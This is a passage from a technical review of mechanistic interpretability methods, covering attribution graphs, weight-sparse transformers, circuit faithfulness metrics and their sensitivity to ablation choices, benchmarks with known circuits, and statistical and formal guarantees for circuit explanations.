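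The team settled on their labels and groups before intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model output the capitals of other states. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is much like an interchange intervention in which they used the graph to choose the variable to swap.

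Other interventions fit the explanation less well. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and give a number ending in 2, but it answered 91.

Such tests are also weaker than they look. The interventions hold MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, so one feature's direct effect on another in that range is guaranteed to match the graph. Only the effects beyond that range, including the effect on the model's answer, can prove the graph wrong. Researchers typically choose the range that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push features well below zero, the value at which they are off, before the answer changes.

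Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on the 18-layer model, using 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly only for the next layer or so, and the differences grew in later layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for effects between nearby layers than for effects that pass through many layers.

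In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that a transcoder can misrepresent a chain of steps. In a toy model with a known circuit, the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. This flaw would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it makes the shortcut in the same graph more doubtful but doesn't threaten the finding about Texas.

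Training the dictionaries also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 GPU-hours for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and 3,844 for one for the 9-billion-parameter version. In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for drawing graphs of openly available models. Arora, Wu and colleagues later questioned whether a dictionary is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This contradicts the large gap that Marks and colleagues found, but fits the MIB result that dictionaries were no better than raw coordinates for locating variables. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction errors, though neurons may still be harder to label.

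### Training a model to have simple circuits

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Researchers would prefer a diagram that holds for every prompt, but when Ameisen and colleagues looked directly at the weights between features, many of the largest made no sense. Millions of features share the residual stream, which causes interference: two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the surest way to remove this interference is to force most of the model's own weights to be zero.

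In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons. The method also sets three-quarters of the activations to zero.

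The graph is as fine-grained as possible. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and for each task trained a mask that turns every node on or off. Because an on-off choice has no useful gradient, the backward pass replaces it with a smooth function. As with other learned masks, a penalty keeps the circuit small. Nodes that are off are held at their average value over the training data. The team ran 256 of these searches for each model and task to tune the settings.

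They pruned every circuit to the same loss, by default 0.15, at which the model gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model ruined the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

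The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which carries the type of mark to the final token and determines the answer.

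These two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the whole model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues hope that, with so few connections, someone could find such a circuit without choosing a task first. That looks much harder for their second example, in which the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The parts they describe have 283 edges, and other parts they left out for simplicity have 1,217 more.

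The bracket circuit led to a correct prediction. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model makes this error, and so do dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced.

Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking descriptions with patching. That is longer than an attribution graph takes, but the result covers a whole task, down to individual weights. The team studied only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. For comparison, they note that the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

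The main obstacle is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. Scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable was still a challenge when Barez and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026. One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

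### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues compare their evidence with causal scrubbing's two conditions. The first condition is that values with the same meaning are interchangeable. They tested something close to this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This worked for some tasks but not for others, partly because some nodes represent more than two cases. One node in the bracket task, for example, distinguishes between no list, a simple list and a nested list.

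The second condition is that resampling the irrelevant nodes does not hurt performance. In early experiments, this condition alone was much harder to meet than the corresponding one for mean ablation. The team acknowledges that the circuits are therefore not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and says that some version of causal scrubbing will eventually be necessary.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average should hurt performance far more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good. They also prefer it to patching between matched prompts, which missed part of the mechanism in another task, where the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name.

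The first argument would be stronger if the circuits were chosen at random, because a search that tries many masks can find the rare ones in which the ablations happen to help. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found evidence of this in small models trained on children's stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

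Some nodes also changed function. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit. In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, and the pruning data always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that used only this rule, and these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

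Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. The experiments therefore count against the pruning, not against training with sparse weights, and they don't show that the published OpenAI circuits are wrong. One commenter suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination.

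Another way to avoid the problem is to skip the search for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to explain one MLP weight at a time across ordinary text. A program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes short Python functions that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. To pass, a function must return "true" on no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the function returns "true" must also undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%.

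The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed, first on the text it came from and then reliably on ten new samples:

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

No one has to read the weights or judge the descriptions, and sparse training keeps its advantage on new text. But a passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation, and most nonzero weights have no passing description.

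## How discovered circuits are scored, and where the scores mislead

ACDC, the gradient methods and learned masks all look for a faithful circuit, but a high faithfulness score may not mean that the search has found the mechanism the model uses. The IOI circuit, for example, kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test but only 22% in the stricter version of causal scrubbing.

### One circuit, many scores

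In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders looked for the source of such differences. They identify six choices in every test of a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths, what to replace the removed values with, which token positions to patch, whether to break the behaviour or restore it, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

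They then rescored the IOI circuit with some of these choices changed. The IOI team had removed whole heads, and cutting edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower when they resampled from three-name sentences instead of averaging over them, and when they ablated at every token position instead of specific ones. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to what the IOI team claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

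A circuit's score can depend on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if we average first. If we score each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The IOI team averaged first, and scoring each prompt first gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The circuit's score also rises with the number of three-name sentences in the average, and it is higher for sentences that name the giver first.

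Scores vary widely around these averages. The middle half of the prompts can span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts score in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider variation between prompts largely benign, because extreme scores often come from how the score is defined rather than from a defect in the circuit. For example, a score that divides by the model's logit difference becomes extremely large on any prompt where that difference is close to zero. This probably accounts for the most extreme scores, but not for the spread among ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

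There may be no single correct ablation, because each one tests the circuit on a different task. Suppose a circuit is meant to explain how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zero ablation sets all activations outside the circuit to zero. This removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that supplies it. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences containing three different names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

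Coding mistakes can distort results more than any of these choices. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that was supposed to zero one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. The program instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads, so it removed a bit of every head. On a simple copying task, its results correlated at 0.057 with those of a corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

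The corrected ranking was stable across two halves of the data (correlation 0.974). But four of its top five heads are in the first two layers and the fifth is in the last, so none is among the IOI circuit's induction heads. Huang couldn't show that the five matter more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task, and a larger rerun weakened the evidence. A result can therefore replicate well on new prompts and still mostly reflect general disruption of the model.

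### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A search may return a list of edges, but researchers often test a larger set. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges on the list.

The two tests can give very different results. In the graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for the largest of their five Pythia models, an attention head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges. If a circuit needs one of them, a source-level test also includes the other 391. The researchers ran both tests on the edges that ACDC had found under all five conditions, which were four ranges of word frequency and a natural mixture. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% with these edges alone and about 97% in the source-level test. The gap was smallest in the smallest model, at 22 percentage points.

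The source-level score is accurate for the larger circuit, but it gives very little information about the edges the search selected. Comparisons between circuits have the same problem, since two lists with few edges in common can look almost the same once the test has added the missing edges.

### Models with known circuits

To check whether a search returns the right circuit, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on toy models compiled with *Tracr* (2023). *Tracr* compares ordinary interpretability research to designing a microscope lens with no familiar shape to test it on. It also acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

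Even in a compiled model, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. In the model that computes the proportion of x's in a list, one edge from the input matters only because it carries each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information but resampling preserves it, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

Conmy and colleagues scored every search against the edges needed under zero ablation, even searches that replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts (resampling). This mismatch helps explain why ACDC did badly in those searches. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling and had every method score individual edges. With these changes, ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scores all recovered the circuits of both toy models perfectly.

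Seth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, so their toolkit reports several checks. In the compiled models, however, the ranking disappears rather than reversing. This still undermines comparisons between methods, because a low score may only mean that the search and the answer key used different ablations.

Compiled models also look very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained more realistic models to contain a chosen circuit. It started with interchange intervention training, which penalises a network if its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's. This method never disturbs the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the algorithm, so those parts can still contribute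 to the computation. The paper found that they did, even in networks with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

Their stricter version penalises the network in three cases:

- It gives a wrong answer on an ordinary run.
- Its answer differs from the algorithm's after a swap of paired parts.
- Its answer changes after a swap of a part that is outside the circuit.

InterpBench contains 86 models trained this way. Most implement small programs, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The models' weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary network. When ACDC pruned the models at various thresholds, their accuracy also changed more like that of ordinarily trained models than the accuracy of compiled models did.

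On the 16 main models, ACDC identified the known edges significantly better than EAP and both the node and edge versions of subnetwork probing. Its advantage over the node version was clear (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas earlier comparisons on hand-made circuits had barely separated the two. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from either ACDC or the edge version of subnetwork probing, so these results don't give a complete ranking.

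Some of the gap may come from the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models have very small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until every swap on the validation data gave the right output. That would handicap EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, though EAP-IG did well anyway. The models are also tiny and run only one algorithm each. Whether the known circuits are correct again depends on the ablation. They hold up under resampling and mean ablation, but under zero ablation, parts outside them also affect the output.

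### When the worse circuit scores higher

When a search returns two circuits of the same size, a researcher might keep the one with the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this is the wrong choice, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion.

To call a choice wrong, they needed a second measure. Their faithfulness score, F, is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The second measure, Q, comes from 100 other prompts:

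Q = share of answers on which the circuit's top choice is the same as the full model's

A match counts even if the model's answer is wrong, except on Greater-Than, where any valid year counts. Q is always computed with the edges outside the circuit filled with values from other prompts, using three different replacements for each prompt. The circuit with the lower Q is the worse of a pair, and the score misranks the pair if that circuit has the higher F.

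To exclude the effect of the search methods, they first edited known circuits, replacing between one part and 75% of the parts with others while keeping the size the same. When F also used values from other prompts, it misranked 4–8% of the pairs in the pretrained models and 1–16% in InterpBench, depending on the task.

They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing with 30 random seeds per task and cut every circuit to the size of the known one. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method in the pretrained models, for three versions of F with different ablations. The numbers in brackets give the average loss in Q when it did, in percentage points:

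| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses in the resampling column are less serious than they look. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, an average loss of 1.1 points means that the circuits differed on about three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were probably close to ties. F and Q also measure different things, since a small change in the probabilities can flip a close answer, while the top answer can stay the same even after a large change. Still, the column shows that a slightly higher faithfulness score is a poor reason to prefer one run of a search over another.

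The losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss. They averaged almost 12 points for subnetwork probing and more than 25 points among the edited Greater-Than circuits. But here F used zeros while Q still used values from other prompts. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from this difference, since Miller and colleagues found that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation.

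Changing the measure helps only somewhat. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the worse circuit in about 8% of the comparisons between search results in the pretrained models. In just under 1% of the comparisons, all three favoured the worse circuit and the loss was at least 5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and the test replaces those signals. A circuit may therefore score well because it still works with the replaced signals, rather than because it contains more of what the model uses. To check this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point, all of which stayed misranked on new prompts. They then restored the model's original signals on some of the edges outside both circuits. For 96 pairs, they found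 a set of edges that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore the incoming signals of about 5% of the eligible components.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence about which circuit is better, because the program had up to 50 attempts per pair and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that Q measures behaviour. A circuit could match all of the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produced them.

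### Circuits that contain two mechanisms

Search methods usually average over a set of prompts and return one circuit, on the assumption that the model handles them all the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false by mixing two tasks in equal parts, addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains.

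They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of the edges. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits fails on the other's task, so the model seems to do the tasks differently. The mixed circuit performs as well as either of them does on its own task, and its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. The evidence for this is in its edges, since 98% of them belong to at least one of the other two circuits and many belong to only one.

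Nobody would mix these tasks by accident, but a single task might also hide several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, or sentences in the active or passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, counting a failure only when the drop in faithfulness was larger than the noise. The table counts pairs of variants, added up over GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

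| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs, plus something extra.

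Wu, Tonin and Cevher also conclude that rephrasing a prompt changes the discovered circuit because different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. CEAP, their modified version of EAP-IG, gives more consistent circuits across batches of similar prompts. This improvement wouldn't remove a real difference between templates, and they found that sparsity doesn't either.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their program scores every edge on each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each group. It separated addition from entity binding and the other mixed tasks without labels. It also mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, and in four of those pairs the circuits clearly covered different variants. For the remaining pairs, its groups were not consistently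 more informative than random ones. A person still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common.

### Several explanations for one network

Suppose a researcher fixes the prompts, the ablation and the measure. There may still be more than one correct answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found multiple explanations at every stage:

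- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network.
- One algorithm could match several different parts of the activations.

A network can compute even a function as simple as "A or B, but not both" in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" and answer yes if it finds either. Interchange interventions can tell some such explanations apart, but in these experiments they often left more than one valid explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the number of valid explanations also grew dramatically with the size of the network.

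Unstable search results are hard to interpret because a model may have several valid circuits for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2025) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits change with its settings. One variant used the median of the edge scores across prompts instead of their sum, and also a different ablation. On Greater-Than in an instruction-tuned Llama model, its circuit and the typical one had only 8.6% of their combined edges in common. On IOI, the circuits found by two variants of EAP had 7.1% in common. The paper concludes that the variants pick out different artefacts of very noisy edge scores. Low overlap alone can't establish that, because two valid circuits could also share few edges.

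### Different edges, same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that very different edge lists can describe the same mechanism. If several routes carry the same signal, a search keeps some and cuts others, and a small change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. They tested this on the 75 circuits that ACDC had found for their word-copying task. The circuits for rare and common words looked specialised because many edges appeared only for one range of word frequency.

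If those edges were specialised, they should help mainly with words from their own range. The team added the edges found for only one range to the edges common to all conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from that range and by 73 points on other words. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Without the common edges, the supposedly specialised edges had no effect. Only about 1% of them turned up in all three repetitions of the search. The team repeated the transfer test on subject–verb agreement, with similar results.

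They also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whichever frequency ranges the words came from. This is weaker support than it seems because the swaps worked best late in the network, where the activation may contain little except the word the model is about to produce. In three of the five models, they worked best at the last layer.

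A more convincing experiment checks whether the transfer test can detect two mechanisms when they exist. The team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, with the first token of the prompt indicating which to use. Six of the models learned both rules. Directly knocking out parts of these models showed that they used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. The circuits ACDC found for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models where the two are clearly distinct.

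Rai and colleagues' results agree with this where the tasks are alike. All nine of their pairs for completing a repeated sequence, which is also a copying task, transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did. The argument for a single mechanism is therefore strong when only the words change and the model just has to copy, and much weaker when the sentence structure changes.

Both studies also give evidence against using overlap to decide whether two circuits are separate mechanisms. In the experiments with variants, pairs of circuits that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 54%, and pairs that transferred only one way had 55%. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds different circuits under two conditions should test each circuit on the other condition before claiming two mechanisms.

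It is unclear whether these models have several routes that can each perform the whole task, or one mechanism from which ACDC keeps different parts. Removing a single circuit's edges cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 copying circuits, so a completely separate backup route is unlikely. The routes could still share a few essential edges and differ everywhere else. Settling this would require targeted removal of several circuits from the same model and a comparison of the effects.

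## Statistical tests, proofs and limits of computation

A network can have several valid circuits for one task, and each circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method, so a single score is weak evidence for a circuit. Some researchers have tried to replace the score with claims that have a known chance of being wrong, or none. The weaker claims are statistical and concern an average over prompts. The strongest are proofs that cover every possible input, and so far they exist only for very small networks.

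### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three claims that data can contradict. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which stands until the data make it implausible. Here, each null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in one respect:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score. The test counts how often the circuit wins and tolerates a true rate between 40% and 60%.
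- **Independence.** If a researcher knocks out the circuit, the score of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's score on the same prompt.
- **Minimality.** Every edge matters. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove an edge from one of those paths. Removing a real edge should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do.

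They applied the tests to two circuits compiled with *Tracr* and four that people had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracr*, share of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| *Tracr*, reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

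The two circuits that failed everything are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The others come from much smaller transformers.

A failure in the first column can mean very little, because the equivalence test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail, while one that scored 5 points too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass. A pass is also weak evidence when there are few prompts, because a circuit passes unless the data reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a bad circuit.

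They therefore added easier tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits also did more damage than knocking out the same number of edges outside it. But when the knocked-out edges were given values from corrupted prompts, knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so the damage partly reflects the replacement values.

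The minimality results are the most useful in practice. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without making either circuit less faithful. Some of the Greater-Than edges that ACDC "missed" were therefore probably unnecessary.

### Confidence bounds that allow peeking

These tests give a verdict on a circuit, but researchers usually report a score, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* observes that they seldom attach any estimate of uncertainty to it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies one for any score between 0 and 1 that averages over many interventions, including interchange intervention accuracy. If a researcher wants the measured average to lie within ε of the true one, with a probability of error of at most δ, this many runs are enough:

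n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 and an error probability δ of 0.05, the required number of runs is ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reporting the best one creates 144 opportunities for a misleading result by chance. The simplest correction divides δ by 144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 runs per head.

The formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which also makes it more likely that a convincing result is due to chance. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true average throughout the experiment. The simplest version divides the allowed error δ among all possible stopping points, with the nth getting 6δ/(π²n²). Reaching the same margin of 0.05 then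 takes about 4,170 runs.

A second version needs far fewer. For each possible value of the true average, it runs an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets against that value as the results arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rules out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 dollars. When the results vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, so the interval shrinks fast.

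Asiaee tried both versions on IOI circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small. The experiment copied the circuit's activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one and measured how much of the logit difference came back. A dash means that 2,000 runs weren't enough:

| Heads in the circuit | Measured recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, simple version | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
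|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | – | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | – | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The certificate in the first row firmly establishes a recovery of 0.964, but not how the model found the name. The three heads are name movers, so copying in their clean activations supplies most of the answer. The method also caps each prompt's recovery at 1 to keep the score in range, so a circuit that overshoots because it lacks the negative name movers would still score 1.

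Confidence sequences also let researchers search for failures without biasing the average. For example, they can draw 30% of the interventions from wherever the explanation seems weakest and give those results less weight. In an experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, this targeted sampling raised the number of runs needed to certify one very accurate explanation from 64 to 131. It was more useful for finding failures than for certifying scores that were already high.

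The digit experiment also showed that the measured agreement depends heavily on the interventions a researcher chooses. Asiaee compared the network with a pruned copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and swapped the activations of randomly chosen units between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the copy agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Both figures can be correct, and statistics can't determine which swap rate is the right test of the explanation. Asiaee cautions that the measure itself may not capture the mechanism, however precisely it is estimated.

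*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to the search. It runs a search method on many randomly altered versions of the dataset and uses the results to decide whether to keep or drop each component. If enough runs agree on a component, the decision provably stays the same for up to a certain number of edits to the dataset. This addresses the unstable edge lists that ACDC and EAP-IG can return, but a stable search can still make the same mistake every time.

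### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

Statistical guarantees allow rare exceptions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) rules them out within a limited region of inputs by using neural network verifiers, programs that can prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. Because a verifier normally examines one network, Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of its circuit into a single network that feeds both the same input. They then use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance within the region. A greedy search much like ACDC removes a part of the circuit only if the proof still succeeds without it.

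They compared this with an ordinary greedy search that checks sampled inputs, using small image classifiers. The middle columns give the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance for every image in a small region around the original ones:

| Dataset | Ordinary search | Search with proofs | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
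| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they averaged 19 convolutional filters, compared with 16 for the ordinary circuits. Most of the ordinary circuits were therefore close to ones that hold throughout the region.

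Hadad and colleagues also replaced the values outside the circuit with every combination the network could produce on a region of inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. Only 33–63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance under this test. The method partly answers the complaint that the choice of ablation is arbitrary, although researchers still have to choose the region.

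Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to pretrained transformers. It takes a mechanism observed on one prompt and proves that the mechanism still holds under small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens. Different words usually have quite different vectors, so the proof may not cover any other sentence, which limits what it adds to the original observation.

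### Compact proofs

Researchers would rather have a guarantee that covers all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a tiny transformer that has a single attention head, reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The 151 copies trained for the paper had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The simplest proof of accuracy is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. But each additional number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64, so the team looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to.

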